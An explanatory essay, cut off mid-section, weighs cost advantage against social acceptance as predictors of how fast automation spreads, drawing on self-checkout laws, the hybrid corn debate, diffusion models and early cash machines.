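# Cost advantage versus social acceptance as predictors of how fast automation spreads

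## What would it mean for cost or acceptance to predict the spread of a machine?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Its speed matters because a trade can shrink mostly through retirement over forty years, but shrinking over five puts people out of work. Forecasts of that speed usually rest on one of two arguments. The cost argument is that a machine spreads as fast as it saves its buyer money. The acceptance argument is that it spreads only as fast as customers, workers, professions and lawmakers allow. Both are plausible, and their forecasts can differ by decades.

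Supermarket self-checkout is an everyday example. David Humble, an American electronics executive, had a prototype in the early 1980s, and the first machines went into a Kroger store in Atlanta in 1986, according to DW's *Our love-hate relationship with self-checkouts*. Kroger's spokesman said that year that even if the machine did extremely well, "it's not going to be a replacement for check-out lanes with cashiers", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Self-Serve Retail Rises on 'Smart Commerce' Technology*.

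The spread of self-checkout since then fits the cost argument fairly well. A machine costs less than a cashier's wages, and shoppers scan their groceries unpaid. DW puts the number of systems installed over that period at nearly half a million. But shoppers also signed petitions, one of them with 120,000 names, and unions objected. *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026), written for the employment law firm Littler, reports that in June 2026 Rhode Island became the first American state to require grocers to keep staffed lanes open beside the machines. A forecaster using wages and machine prices in 1986 might have predicted roughly the right number of installations without foreseeing the law.

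### Available, used, displacing

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users over time. Economists have distinguished it from invention and innovation since Joseph Schumpeter's work in the 1930s. *Time for a Change* (Grubler, 1997) illustrates the difference with nuclear power. The invention came in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor proved the principle. The innovation came sixteen years later, when a plant in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate commercial electricity. Diffusion was the growth over the next forty years to more than a hundred reactors, which supplied about a fifth of American electricity.

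Forecasts of automation often run together three outcomes that can lie just as far apart:

- The machine is available: someone sells it and it works.
- People use it for a real share of the work.
- It displaces labour, so that employers need fewer human hours for the task.

An Atlanta store had self-checkout machines in 1986, but self-checkout has been slow to displace cashiers. In *Cashiers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that American cashier jobs will fall 10% between 2024 and 2034, and it attributes the fall to online shopping as well as self-checkout.

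The use of a machine can also fall. In September 2025 Long Beach, California, began to require one worker for every three self-checkouts, and four Vons supermarkets there could no longer run theirs, according to KABC's *Self-checkout at some Long Beach stores closed due to new staffing ordinance* (2025). The machines were still in the stores, so a count of machines sold would not have shown the drop in use.

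The gap between use and displacement is the easiest to overlook, because a machine that helps a worker looks much like one that replaces a worker. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) defines a task as exposed to automation only if typical employers would cut the human labour on a sizeable share of its core, which excludes help that leaves hours unchanged.

### The S-shaped curve

Plotted against time, the share of possible users who have adopted a machine usually makes an S. A few adopt early, then many, then the stragglers. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

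P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here P(t) is the share that has adopted by time t. K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, which can be well below 100%. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half of K and grows fastest. The steepness, k, is the diffusion speed. Since k is hard to picture, researchers usually convert it into the number of years adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of K.

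The conversion is short. Adoption stands at 10% of K when the denominator equals 10, so e^(−k(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − ln(9)/k. It stands at 90% when the denominator equals 10/9, so the exponential term is 1/9 and t = t0 + ln(9)/k. The difference between the two dates is 2·ln(9)/k, which is the same as:

duration = ln(81) / k ≈ 4.39 / k

With k = 0.16 per year, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 27.5 years. That is an ordinary pace, since the largest number of the 265 American cases that Grubler collected took between fifteen and thirty years. The climb from 1% to 50% takes about as long, ln(99)/k or 28.7 years.

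Fitting the curve to early data, though, gives some information about the growth rate k but almost none about the ceiling K, because growth far below the ceiling is almost exponential. At k = 0.16, for example, a machine with twice the ceiling and a midpoint 4.3 years later would produce nearly the same first data points.

An S-shaped adoption curve is also no evidence for either argument, because different causes can produce it. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, describes two mechanisms that produce this shape. In one, buyers differ in how much they would gain, and more of them find the machine worth having as its price falls. In the other, buyers are all alike but learn about the machine from one another. Economists call these the probit model and the epidemic model, the names used in the survey *Models of Technology Diffusion*.

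### The buyer's sum

The cost argument comes down to a sum that any buyer could do. The machine pays when:

labour saved per year > capital charge + running cost

The capital charge spreads the purchase price over the machine's life, with interest. For a life of n years and an interest rate r, it is price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) per year.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a test of this kind to computer vision, software that interprets images, in *Beyond AI Exposure*. Their example is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. The same system might be worthwhile if many bakeries shared the fixed cost. Svanberg and colleagues call the break-even size the minimum viable scale. They estimated that, at the prices of the time,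 American firms would find it worthwhile to automate vision tasks that accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for such work.

A hypothetical supermarket pays $130,000 to buy and install six self-checkouts that last five years. At 5% interest, the capital charge is about $30,000 a year (Svanberg and colleagues assume the same life and rate). Maintenance, software and extra theft cost another $18,000 a year. After subtracting the attendant's time, the machines save 3,500 cashier-hours a year, worth $63,000 at $18 an hour. The cost advantage is therefore about $15,000 a year, or 15 cents a purchase if 100,000 purchases a year go through the machines.

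In this store, the machines reach cost parity, meaning they do the work as cheaply as a person, at a wage of about $13.70 an hour. If the machines cost half as much, the parity wage would fall to about $9.40. A store with the same machines but half the business would reach parity only at a wage above $27.

A forecast based on cost has to use the full cost of adopting a machine, not just the purchase price. Hall cites Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that the full cost of adopting networked computer systems was about ten times the cost of the hardware. Much of the difference is the cost of complementary changes such as training, new equipment and reorganising the workplace. A forecaster who leaves these out will predict cost parity years too early and may then mistake the delay for reluctance to adopt.

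Reluctance can be included in the cost calculation. Suppose shoppers will use the machines only for 20 cents off. Or suppose shoppers have no objection, but the law restricts the machines. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) requires, from January 2027, one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and bars stores from giving other duties to an employee who is monitoring the machines. Suppose complying keeps 1,000 cashier-hours on the payroll that the machines would otherwise have freed.

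| Per year | No objection | 20-cent discount | Staffing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | $63,000 | $63,000 | $45,000 |
| Capital charge | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Running cost | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Discounts | none | $20,000 | none |
| Gain or loss | +$15,000 | −$5,000 | −$3,000 |

Shoppers can have this effect without asking for a discount. If a quarter of them go to the cashier instead, and the hours saved fall in proportion, the store loses $750 a year.

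Acceptance can be counted as a cost as long as the objection has a price, and some objections do not. Rhode Island's penalties are a borderline case. After one written warning, a store owes for each day of violation the wages of a four-hour shift at its best-paid clerk's rate, which is $72 if that rate is $18. A grocer could treat that as a fee and carry on. Thirty days after notice, however, continued violation becomes an unlawful act under the state's deceptive-trade law. A flat cap is even harder to treat as a cost. In 2019 Oregon's union federation proposed a limit of two self-checkouts per store, in an initiative that never reached the ballot. Under such a cap, a store could not add a third machine however much it would save, so the cap would lower K whatever happened to prices.

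### Whose acceptance, and how much the word covers

Users, workers, professions and lawmakers can all hold a machine back. Users can go elsewhere, though what they say they want (their stated preference, as in a petition) may differ from the checkout lane they choose on a busy evening (their revealed preference). Workers can bargain, strike or lobby. Professions have a power that cashiers lack, because law or custom reserves certain work for licensed people. By refusing to sign off, a doctor can stop a machine that patients would happily use. Lawmakers can tax, restrict or forbid a machine, often on behalf of one of the other groups.

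In Rhode Island the groups overlapped. In the legislature's account of the signing, *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), the governor thanks members of the grocery workers' union. One sponsor spoke of frustrated elderly shoppers. The other, Representative Megan Cotter, called it "a jobs issue" and objected that stores use the machines to employ fewer people. Her objection makes it hard to treat cost and acceptance as separate forces, because the more labour a machine saves, the better it pays and the more reason workers have to fight it. Grubler argues that opposition can also help, by weeding out some technologies and prompting improvements in others, which may then spread further.

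Whether cost or acceptance better predicts the spread of a machine may depend on how broadly "acceptance" is defined. It can mean only people's willingness to let a machine do the work, or it can also include institutional barriers such as laws, licences, liability rules, insurance terms and labour contracts. Hall gives the example of plastic plumbing pipe, which lowers building costs but spread slowly in many places because of existing building codes. Few householders presumably had strong feelings about pipe, so acceptance explains most of the delay only if the term includes those codes.

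Neither meaning is quite satisfactory. Under the broad one, a rule counts as a refusal even if its drafters never considered the machine. The narrow one excludes the Rhode Island law, even though that law clearly arose from how shoppers and cashiers felt.

### Telling the two apart

If cost determines how a machine spreads, high-wage places and large firms should adopt it first, and a price cut should bring in new buyers. Hall recounts that American farmers put off buying the mechanical reaper until wages had risen enough to make it profitable. Each buyer should switch once the machine costs no more than the method it replaces. Because buyers differ, they reach that point at different times, so total adoption rises gradually and jumps only where many buyers are alike.

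If acceptance determines how fast a machine spreads, adoption should lag even after the machine costs no more than the labor it replaces. The delay should end when a rule or an attitude changes, even if prices don't, and two towns with the same wages should adopt the machine at different rates if their rules or attitudes differ. Long Beach looks like such a case. Its ordinance took effect on September 22, 2025, and KABC reported closed lanes three days later. But the ordinance worked by raising the wage bill, so it would probably count as a cost too.

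Delay after parity is weaker evidence of refusal than it looks, because it can have other causes. Hall explains that buyers cannot recover most of the money they spend on adoption, so waiting can be the better choice when the benefits are uncertain. Some buyers wait until their old equipment wears out. A person still working beside the machine doesn't prove refusal either. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the bakery work, finds that the last few points of accuracy are so expensive that the cheapest arrangement is often to have a machine do part of the task and a person do the rest. In its model, firms acting alone would find it worth automating work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly in this partial way.

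The shape of the adoption curve can also help identify why a machine spreads. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) works out the early adoption patterns that different causes should produce. If people only delay acting, adoption slows from the start and the curve is not S-shaped. If they adopt after hearing about the machine from other users, the percentage growth rate falls steadily. If they wait until enough others have adopted, which is close to acceptance in the narrow sense, early growth can be faster than exponential.

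Falling cost produces no such distinctive pattern. If it drives adoption, the share of buyers who have adopted by time t is F(θ(t)), where θ(t) is how far the cost has fallen and F gives the share of buyers who find the machine worthwhile at that cost. Any rising curve can be written in this form, so the model has, in Young's words, "no predictive power" unless F and θ are known separately. A cost forecast is therefore testable only if the forecaster states beforehand the expected price path and how the cost at which the machine becomes worthwhile varies among buyers. A forecast based on acceptance must also be specific. If reluctance is measured only by how long adoption took, any delay can be attributed to reluctance. To make a usable forecast, the forecaster must name the reluctant group, how it can hold the machine back, and what event would end the delay.

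The binding constraint, meaning the one obstacle whose removal would speed adoption at a given moment, can also be cost at one time and acceptance at another. In the hypothetical supermarket, if no one objects, the machines are profitable as long as the bank costs less than about $195,000. At a higher price, repealing a staffing law would not lead the store to buy them, because they would still lose money. If the price is below that threshold but the machines are banned, a further price cut would have no effect on adoption.

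## What has research on diffusion found about profit and acceptance?

Much of what researchers know about profit and acceptance goes back to a dispute over hybrid corn. Much like the grocer, an Iowa farmer in the 1930s had to decide whether to pay more at the start, hoping to earn it back, and give up a familiar way of working. Farmers had always saved seed from the best ears of their own crop. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines of corn, gave heavier yields rather than saving labour as a machine might. But seed saved from a hybrid crop did badly the next year, so farmers who switched had to buy new seed every spring.

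Bryce Ryan, a rural sociologist at Iowa State, got funding in 1941 to study how the seed had spread. He hoped the answer would help the state's experiment station get its other inventions onto farms, according to *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003). Ryan and his colleague Neal Gross interviewed farmers in two Iowa communities and published the results in 1943. A few farmers had adopted the seed first, and the rest had followed. Most had heard of it from salesmen, but their neighbours had persuaded them to use it. Each farmer who accepted it, Ryan and Gross wrote, "offers new stimulus to the remaining ones".

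*Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* relied on farmers' memories of decisions that were in some cases more than ten years old. A neighbour's field was also the best place to see whether the seed was profitable, so the influence of neighbours doesn't show that profit mattered less. Hybrid corn also met unusually little resistance. Ryan and Gross noted that farmers had accepted it more quickly and completely than other practices that scientists recommended. It left the experimental stage in about 1927, and nearly every Iowa farmer was using it a little over ten years later.

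### Griliches's curves

Other states adopted hybrid corn much more slowly than Iowa, and Zvi Griliches (1957) set out to explain why in *Hybrid Corn*. He summarized each region's record with three numbers from the logistic curve: when the seed arrived, how fast it then spread, and the share of corn land at which it levelled off. He dated the arrival at 10% of that share instead of at the curve's usual midpoint.

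To fit the curve, he plotted the data on logistic graph paper and adjusted the ceiling K until the points lay roughly on a straight line. With K fixed, the S-curve becomes a linear equation:

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

Here P is the share of corn acreage under hybrids and t is time in years. Ordinary least squares then gives a and the slope b, which is the diffusion speed. Griliches left out observations below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling, where small errors in the data have large effects. He did this for 31 states and for 132 smaller crop reporting districts, and nearly all the fits were very close. Four of the states show how much the curves differed (the durations follow from his slopes):

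| State | Hybrids reach 10% of ceiling | Slope b | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Griliches showed that Georgia lagged twelve years behind Iowa mostly because suitable hybrids arrived later, rather than because farmers were reluctant to plant them. A hybrid that thrives in Iowa may fail in Georgia, because the growing season, pests and diseases differ. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each area, and southern farmers had no satisfactory ones to buy before the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to places with a lot of corn land, where selling was cheap. When Griliches grouped districts by the year hybrids arrived, the correlation between that year and the density of corn land was −0.82.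 Without the Southeast, where experiment stations had been slow to produce hybrids, it was −0.94.

Griliches used the slopes of the adoption curves to measure how quickly farmers accepted hybrid corn, since seed was rarely scarce after the first few years. Agronomists believed that hybrids yielded more than the old varieties by about the same percentage everywhere, usually put at 15% to 20%. With a 20% improvement, a farmer who already harvested 50 bushels an acre would gain 10 bushels, while one who harvested 20 would gain only 4. Griliches could therefore use the yield before hybrids as a measure of profit per acre. He added the average corn acreage per farm, since a farmer with more corn had more to gain in total.

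Those two variables explained about two-thirds of the variation in slopes between states, and between 57% and 69% across the districts, depending on the form of the regression and on whether Griliches used old yields or the gains that farmers reported. In one of the district regressions, ten more bushels an acre was associated with a slope 0.16 higher. Where the ceiling was close to 100%, raising the slope from 0.50 to 0.66 would cut the time needed to go from 10% to 90% adoption from 8.8 years to 6.7. Griliches also tried an index of living standards, since sociologists thought that better-off farmers accepted new methods sooner, but the index had no significant effect.

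This is good evidence that profit predicts where a technology will spread faster, but weaker evidence about when. Griliches also tried to explain year-to-year changes in adoption in Kansas using the price of corn, the price of seed and the advantage of hybrids. The upward trend was so strong that these variables explained nothing significant beyond it. In the logistic curve, adoption rises with time alone, and Griliches (1998) recalled in the introduction to *R&D and Productivity* that he had been "not entirely happy" with that.

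### Congruence against profitability

Sociologists Lowell Brandner and Murray Straus answered in a three-page note in *Rural Sociology* (1959), which compared profitability with congruence, meaning how well a new practice fits what people already do. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* summarises their finding that hybrid sorghum, another grain crop, spread at a dramatic rate where farmers were already growing hybrid corn. Those farmers were presumably already used to paying for seed every year and to trusting a breeder's judgement over their own.

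Familiarity and profit overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate. If Griliches was right, hybrid corn had spread furthest where it was most profitable, and some of the same land may have been good for hybrid sorghum too. Experience with one hybrid also makes the next one cheaper to try, because the farmer has less to learn. To separate the effects of familiarity and profit, a researcher would need places where farmers knew hybrid corn well but had little to gain from hybrid sorghum, or the reverse.

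Griliches called the choice between congruence and profitability a false dichotomy. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he accepted that personality, education and social surroundings could determine which farmer in a district adopted hybrids first, but he thought these differences mostly cancelled out between regions. He also admitted that his measures were hard to tell apart from social ones, because poor people and poor corn tended to be found in the same places in the United States. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but the land was dry and yields were low and variable. Hybrids stalled there at about 30% to 60% of corn acreage.

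In 1961 Eugene Havens and Everett Rogers replied that the main force behind adoption was the "interaction effect", the influence of people who have adopted on people who have not. Griliches called that another false dichotomy. The argument gradually ended in agreement that adoption depends on "an array of factors, not too well understood", in the words of *Adoption of agricultural technology*, a later review. Hall thinks that both economic and social factors probably mattered, but that the economic ones alone explained the differences between states fairly well.

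Both sides may have been right, because their studies compared different things. Ryan and Gross studied farmers in two communities in one state, where the gain from the seed probably differed little from farm to farm, so the order of adoption depended mostly on social factors. Griliches compared Iowa with Georgia. The gain differed a great deal between the two states, and personal differences among farmers averaged out. Forecasting how fast a machine will spread through a country is closer to Griliches's question, while forecasting which hospital or shop will buy it first is closer to Ryan and Gross's.

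Griliches predicted that where farmers seemed to be ignoring a profit, a closer look would show that the change was less profitable than it appeared. That rule can explain any delay if it is applied after the fact, and so can blaming every delay on reluctance.

Rogers, a sociologist, went on to write the field's standard textbook, *Diffusion of Innovations*. He lists five attributes that affect whether people adopt something new:

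- relative advantage, or how much better it is than what it replaces;
- compatibility with existing habits and social norms, which is close to congruence;
- complexity;
- trialability, or how easily a buyer can test it;
- observability, or how easily the buyer can judge the result of the test.

Hall translates most of Rogers's five attributes of innovations into economic terms. Relative advantage is roughly the ratio of benefits to costs. Complexity raises the cost of learning and of complementary changes, while trialability and observability reduce uncertainty. Hybrid corn was easy to try, since a farmer could plant one field with it and compare. Almost no Iowa farmer planted only hybrids the first time. Compatibility is the only one of the five attributes that comes close to social acceptance.

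Rogers's terms also reflect a bias that he later acknowledged. He called the first people to adopt "innovators" and the last "laggards", which implies that everyone should adopt and that only slow adoption needs explaining.

### Was the seed worth buying?

Some farmers who were slow to adopt hybrid corn may have judged its gains more accurately than those who adopted it early. In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, Sutch (2008) reexamined field trials in which Iowa farmers had grown hybrids alongside older varieties. In 95 comparisons from 1926 to 1933, the hybrids yielded about 9% more on average, not 15% to 20%. In the district where farmers first adopted them in large numbers, the advantage was 7%.

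Hybrid seed cost about $3 an acre in Iowa during the Depression, since a bushel cost $6 and planted two acres. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so the seed had to add about nine bushels an acre to pay for itself. But the average Iowa farm grew only 38 bushels an acre in those years, and a typical farmer could therefore expect to gain fewer than four. Even the skilled farmers who ran the trials could expect only about six. A gain of just under four bushels would roughly have covered the same seed cost at the late-1920s corn price of 85 cents.

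Sutch asks why anyone bought hybrid seed at all. Part of his answer is Henry Agard Wallace, who founded the Pioneer Hi-Bred seed company and kept a financial interest in it after becoming Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. Pioneer gave some farmers enough free seed for half their land and took half of the extra crop in return, which moved the risk from the buyer to the seller. Wallace's department devoted its 1936 yearbook to plant and animal breeding and promised yield gains of up to 35% in a headline. Salesmen also had to overcome some reluctance, because many farmers were proud of their skill in choosing seed and hybrids made that skill useless.

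In the droughts of 1934 and 1936, Iowa farmers abandoned 30% to 40% of the corn they had planted. Hybrids had their greatest relative advantage in bad years. The president of another seed company recalled that in many parts of Iowa in 1936, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn. The next year the hybrid share of corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois. Breeders kept improving the seed, so farmers had no reason to go back to other corn.

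Sutch admits he can't say how much of the jump was due to the drought and how much to the yearbook, since both came in 1936. His break-even calculation also uses the lowest corn prices of the Depression, so it is a better guide to 1932 than to 1936. All his trial results come from Iowa. If Griliches overstated the advantage of hybrids by the same proportion everywhere, his ranking of regions and most of his result would still hold.

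Griliches treated the advantage of hybrid corn as constant and attributed the delay in adoption to the time farmers needed to notice it. On Sutch's figures, however, the advantage was too small to cover the price of the seed during the worst of the Depression, and few farmers bought it then. Hybrids made up only 0.7% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1933. This fits the cost argument and partly supports Griliches's remark about taking a closer look. The drought is harder to classify because it made the seed worth more as insurance against a bad year but also let farmers see the difference for themselves.

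### Imitators and thresholds

Neither side of the corn dispute had explained why adoption should follow a logistic curve. Edwin Mansfield, an economist, offered an explanation in 1961, which David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out. It is the epidemic model, in which buyers learn about a machine from one another, applied to firms. If P is the share of firms that have adopted and firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). If n measures how readily such meetings lead to adoption, then:

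dP/dt = n·P(1 − P)

Dividing both sides by P(1 − P) and integrating gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + nt. This is Griliches's equation with a ceiling of 100% and n as the slope. With n = 0.5, adoption grows by 4.5 percentage points a year when 10% of firms have the machine and by 12.5 points a year when half of them do.

Mansfield also modelled n as higher for more profitable machines and lower for those that need a larger initial investment. He tested this on twelve innovations in four industries (coal, railways, iron and steel, and brewing), including diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines. The logistic curve summarised the data well, and profit and investment size explained most of the differences in speed, as Griliches reported in 1960. Mansfield also found weak evidence that firms in less concentrated industries adopted sooner. He later applied the approach to industrial robots.

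Twelve innovations is a small sample for an equation with two explanatory variables and differences between industries. The share of firms already using a machine could speed adoption because other firms hear about it, because they fear losing business to rivals, or because the machine seems less strange once others use it. The last reason is social acceptance, so a good fit can't show that acceptance was unimportant. The equation also has no separate term for workers, so if miners had fought a machine, their resistance would have appeared only as a lower n.

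Paul David, an economic historian, thought economists were putting too much weight on ignorance as a reason for slow adoption. In the lectures he recalls in the 2003 paper, he assumed that everyone knew about the new technology and wanted to maximise profit. He didn't think this was realistic, but it let him show that adoption would still take time. He criticised Griliches for not modelling the individual farmer's choice and for ignoring fixed costs, which can make an innovation unprofitable for a small user.

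His best-known example, which he first published in 1966, is the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain. A reaper cost the same whether the farmer had ten acres or a hundred, so there was a threshold size:

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / (labour saved per acre × wage)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reaper costs $20 a year and saves half a day's work per acre at a wage of $1 a day. A farmer needs at least 40 acres of grain to break even. If the wage rises to $1.25, the threshold drops to 32 acres, and farmers with between 32 and 40 acres become buyers, although the machine and its reputation haven't changed. As in the probit model, a steadily falling threshold can produce an S-curve without any word of mouth.

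David's threshold makes a cost forecast testable, because a forecaster could collect farm sizes, wages and reaper prices before farmers bought the reapers. Griliches found that hybrid corn spread faster where farms grew more corn. This may partly reflect a threshold too, if the cost of learning about the seed was about the same on small and large farms.

British farmers were slower than Americans to buy reapers. Hall reports David's two explanations, that many British farms were too small and that hedgerows cut the land into small fields that didn't suit the machine. The hedgerows were a cost that would not appear in the price of a reaper or in a survey of farmers' opinions. Removing them would have been a complementary change to adopting the reaper.

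### 1,750 adoption curves

Corn, locomotives and reapers are only a few cases, and researchers chose them partly because they had good records. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) used 5,990 national series on 130 technologies, from canals and washing machines to vaccines and mobile phones. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and kept those with a close fit and a plausible steepness, which left 1,750 series covering 112 technologies. (The unedited manuscript gives a conflicting count of 1,555 in its methods section.) The median steepness was 0.16, which means it takes 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of the final level.

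The manuscript lists the median steepness for various kinds of technology. In years, the differences are large:

| Kind of technology | Median steepness k | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 0.26 | 17 |
| Bought mainly by individuals | 0.22 | 20 |
| Not a replacement for an older technology | 0.22 | 20 |
| Simple | 0.19 | 23 |
| Standardised | 0.19 | 23 |
| Bought mainly by firms | 0.16 | 27 |
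| Replacement for an older technology | 0.13 | 34 |
| Complex | 0.12 | 37 |
| Customised for each user | 0.11 | 40 |
| Infrastructure | 0.08 | 55 |

Newer technologies also spread faster. The median diffusion time fell from 44 years for the oldest technology in the analysis, which reached the market in 1743, to about 7 years for the newest, from 2011. Technologies that were small and cheap, used little material or wore out quickly spread faster too. Greene and colleagues expected replacements to spread more easily than technologies that did something new, but replacements spread more slowly. This matters for automation because a machine that takes over a job always competes with an existing way of doing it.

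Public acceptance of technology had no significant link with how fast technologies spread. This result comes from by far the largest sample in this literature, but the measure of acceptance is a poor test of the acceptance argument. The researchers used answers to two questions in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, about whether science and technology make life better and easier. They averaged each country's answers over the years in which a technology was taking off there. Respondents did not rate the technology itself, so if people in a country liked televisions but feared nuclear power, both would get a score drawn from the same general questions.

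The score is also missing for 1,354 of the 1,750 series, and it varies little in the remaining 396. On the question about making life better, the middle half of the scores fell between about 6.3 and 7.3, so even a real effect would be hard to detect. It's fair to conclude that general optimism about technology doesn't help predict diffusion speed, but the data can't show whether people's willingness to use a particular machine does.

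The cost argument doesn't get a proper test either. "Cheaper" here means a low price per unit in the technology's first year on the market, which isn't the same as a cost advantage because it leaves out what the buyer saves. A $200,000 machine that replaces four workers may be more profitable than a $50 gadget that replaces nobody. Greene and colleagues also summarise each curve by a single steepness, so they can't show what happens when a price falls halfway through, a limitation they acknowledge. When they looked only at technologies that firms buy, which include most automation, the link between low price and speed disappeared.

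Country characteristics in general explained little. Richer countries and democracies adopted faster, but the advantage of democracies was not consistent for individual technologies. A state's capacity to carry out its policies accounted for about 2% of the variation.

No combination of characteristics explained more than 32% of the variation in how fast technologies spread, so a forecast based on a new machine's size, price, complexity and launch date would still be very uncertain. The year a technology first reached the market explained 27% alone. That date stands in for whatever has changed over the centuries, perhaps trade and communications, but its apparent effect may be partly an artefact. Greene and colleagues warn that the older technologies in their data may be more complex and radical than the recent ones, because modern statistics cover minor products that no one would have counted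 in 1850.

A larger problem with using these data to judge acceptance is that the cases in which it mattered most are the most likely to be missing. The collection contains only technologies that reached the market and left public records of their use, so a country that refused a machine outright has no curve for it. The filter then removes series with a poor fit or a declining trend, so a machine that spread for a while and was then banned would probably drop out. In the remaining series, steepness (k) measures only the pace towards the final level, so a law that halved the eventual number of users without changing that pace would not change k.

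### Closer looks at culture and rules

Hall's survey includes a second attempt to measure culture across countries, a 2002 study by Gerard Tellis, Stefan Stremersch and Eden Yin of when household goods took off in different European countries. Some of their measures were inventive. For example, they used the ratio of Protestants to Catholics to measure the "need for achievement". Taken separately, a few of the measures predicted take-off, and dislike of uncertainty seemed to delay it. Once the researchers accounted for how many households already had the product, cultural variables added little on average. The strongest predictor was whether the product provided entertainment or information, like a television, or did housework, like a washing machine. But they had no consistent price data, so cost could explain some of that difference.

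The effect of acceptance is easier to detect when researchers study one practice in one place. Rogers describes communities where people could have prevented diarrhoeal disease by boiling their drinking water. Boiling required little or no new equipment, but many people refused because their traditions sharply distinguished the qualities of hot and cold water. A national survey about science and technology would probably miss a belief like that.

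Rules can also slow a technology that nobody objects to, as building codes did with plastic pipe. They can also affect adoption by changing prices. Largely because of regulators' decisions, American phone companies charged a flat monthly fee for local calls, while those in most other rich countries charged by use. When households began to reach the internet through the phone line, an hour online cost an American nothing extra, and Hall names this as a main reason why home internet use spread much faster in the United States. Text messaging on mobile phones was relatively cheaper in Europe and Japan, and it spread faster there.

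The electric motor fits neither argument very well. Motors supplied about 4% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1898 and did not reach their ceiling of about 90% until around 1940. David showed in another study that factory owners had to redesign the building's layout and reassign the work to get the full benefit. That was expensive in an existing plant, so companies often waited until they built a new one.

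## Did cash machines wait for customers to trust them?

Like the electric motor in factories, the cash machine went on sale years before banks had the rest of the system it needed. Barclays opened Britain's first in June 1967, and nine days later Swedish savings banks showed theirs to the press in Uppsala (Bátiz-Lazo, Karlsson and Thodenius, *Building Bankomat*, 2009). In both countries, most people did not use one for at least another decade.

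In *The Diffusion of Process Innovation in the UK Financial Sector*, Gourlay (1999) counted the cash machines that British banks and building societies (mutual savings and mortgage lenders) ran at the end of each year. The count starts with the second generation of machines, which went on sale in 1972.

| End of year | Cash machines in Britain | Institutions running them, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
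| 1973 | 230 | 1 |
| 1977 | 875 | 4 |
| 1980 | 1,735 | 8 |
| 1983 | 5,483 | 11 |
| 1986 | 10,032 | 27 |
| 1990 | 16,730 | 35 |
| 1996 | 20,984 | 35 |

The number of cash machines passed 10% of its 1996 level during 1981 and 90% during 1994. That took thirteen years, about half the typical time Greene and colleagues found for technologies that firms buy. Machines in shops and petrol stations later pushed the total much higher, so the 1996 level wasn't the maximum. But growth was clearly quick once it began, and the puzzle is mostly why it was so slow in the fourteen years before 1981.

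### Machines that could not see the account

Early cash machines worked offline. They released cash against a card or a paper voucher, and a clerk later entered the withdrawal in the customer's account. In Sweden, a formula linked each card's number to its PIN, and somebody worked it out. Over one Easter holiday, a thief travelled around the country taking money from each machine on the way. In October 1971, new security problems were so bad that the savings banks, which by then had more reason than their customers to distrust the machines, considered shutting them all down.

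A cash machine connected to the bank's central computer could check a customer's balance before paying out. A savings bank computer centre in Malmö connected one in August 1968, but most Swedish machines stayed offline. In 1971 Jan Rydh, who ran the savings banks' computer company, decided on impulse at a conference in Chicago to write off the offline machines and start again. The first of the new machines, which updated accounts immediately, opened in Falun in May 1977.

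Britain's Trustee Savings Banks, a federation of local banks, needed that connection more than most because their customers had no overdrafts. They tried it at six Manchester branches in 1974. The big commercial banks still worked from the previous night's balances in the mid-1980s, and by then British banks as a whole ran more than 6,000 machines. Real-time computing was a complementary change that only some banks needed, so its cost can't explain the wait everywhere.

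### Too little traffic for the price

In 1977 a top-of-the-range cash machine from the American manufacturer Burroughs cost $25,000 to $40,000, or $860 to $1,400 a month to rent. The savings banks' managers thought this too expensive. Their accountants had calculated that the machines would be worthwhile only if they sharply reduced transactions at the counter.

Swedish figures suggest how far away that was. In November 1972 a consortium of commercial banks, rural credit societies and the post office opened 15 machines in Stockholm, and added more over the next year. By January 1974 it had issued 29,443 cards and paid out 66 million kronor in withdrawals averaging 268 kronor. That is about 246,000 withdrawals, or at most 40 per machine per day.

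If a machine saved 20 cents of a teller's time per withdrawal, an invented but reasonable figure for the 1970s, it would need 5,650 withdrawals a month, or nearly 190 a day, to cover a rent of $1,130 a month, the middle of the Burroughs range. The rent doesn't include the work of refilling the machine with notes.

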